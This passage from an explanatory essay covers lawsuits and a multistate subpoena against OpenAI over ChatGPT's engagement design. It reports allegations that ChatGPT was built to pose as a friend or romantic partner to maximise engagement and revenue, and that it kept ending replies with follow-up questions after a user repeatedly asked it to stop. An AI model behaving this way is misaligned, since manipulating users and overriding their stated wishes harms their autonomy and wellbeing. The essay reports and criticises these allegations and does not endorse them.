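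Florida had made the Kantian charge more plainly in June, identifying a company, a bond with users and the income that bond was supposed to produce. Shanley reports in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman* that the state accuses OpenAI of building ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" so as to maximise engagement and subscription revenue.

In a private suit described in NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, Rita Chesterton alleges that she repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with follow-up questions and suggestions, and that it kept going back to them. If so, this is at least partly a denial of autonomy, whether or not anyone at OpenAI wanted to keep her chatting. The remedy would be to make ChatGPT keep following such a request once a user has made it.

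The eight states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT operates. A judge could enforce a rule about goodbyes fairly easily because anyone can check compliance from outside the company, but enforcing an order about training objectives would require inspecting OpenAI's records. Some of those records may already be on their way to investigators. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that New York's attorney general served OpenAI in June with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states that demands, among other things, records of how it keeps users engaged.
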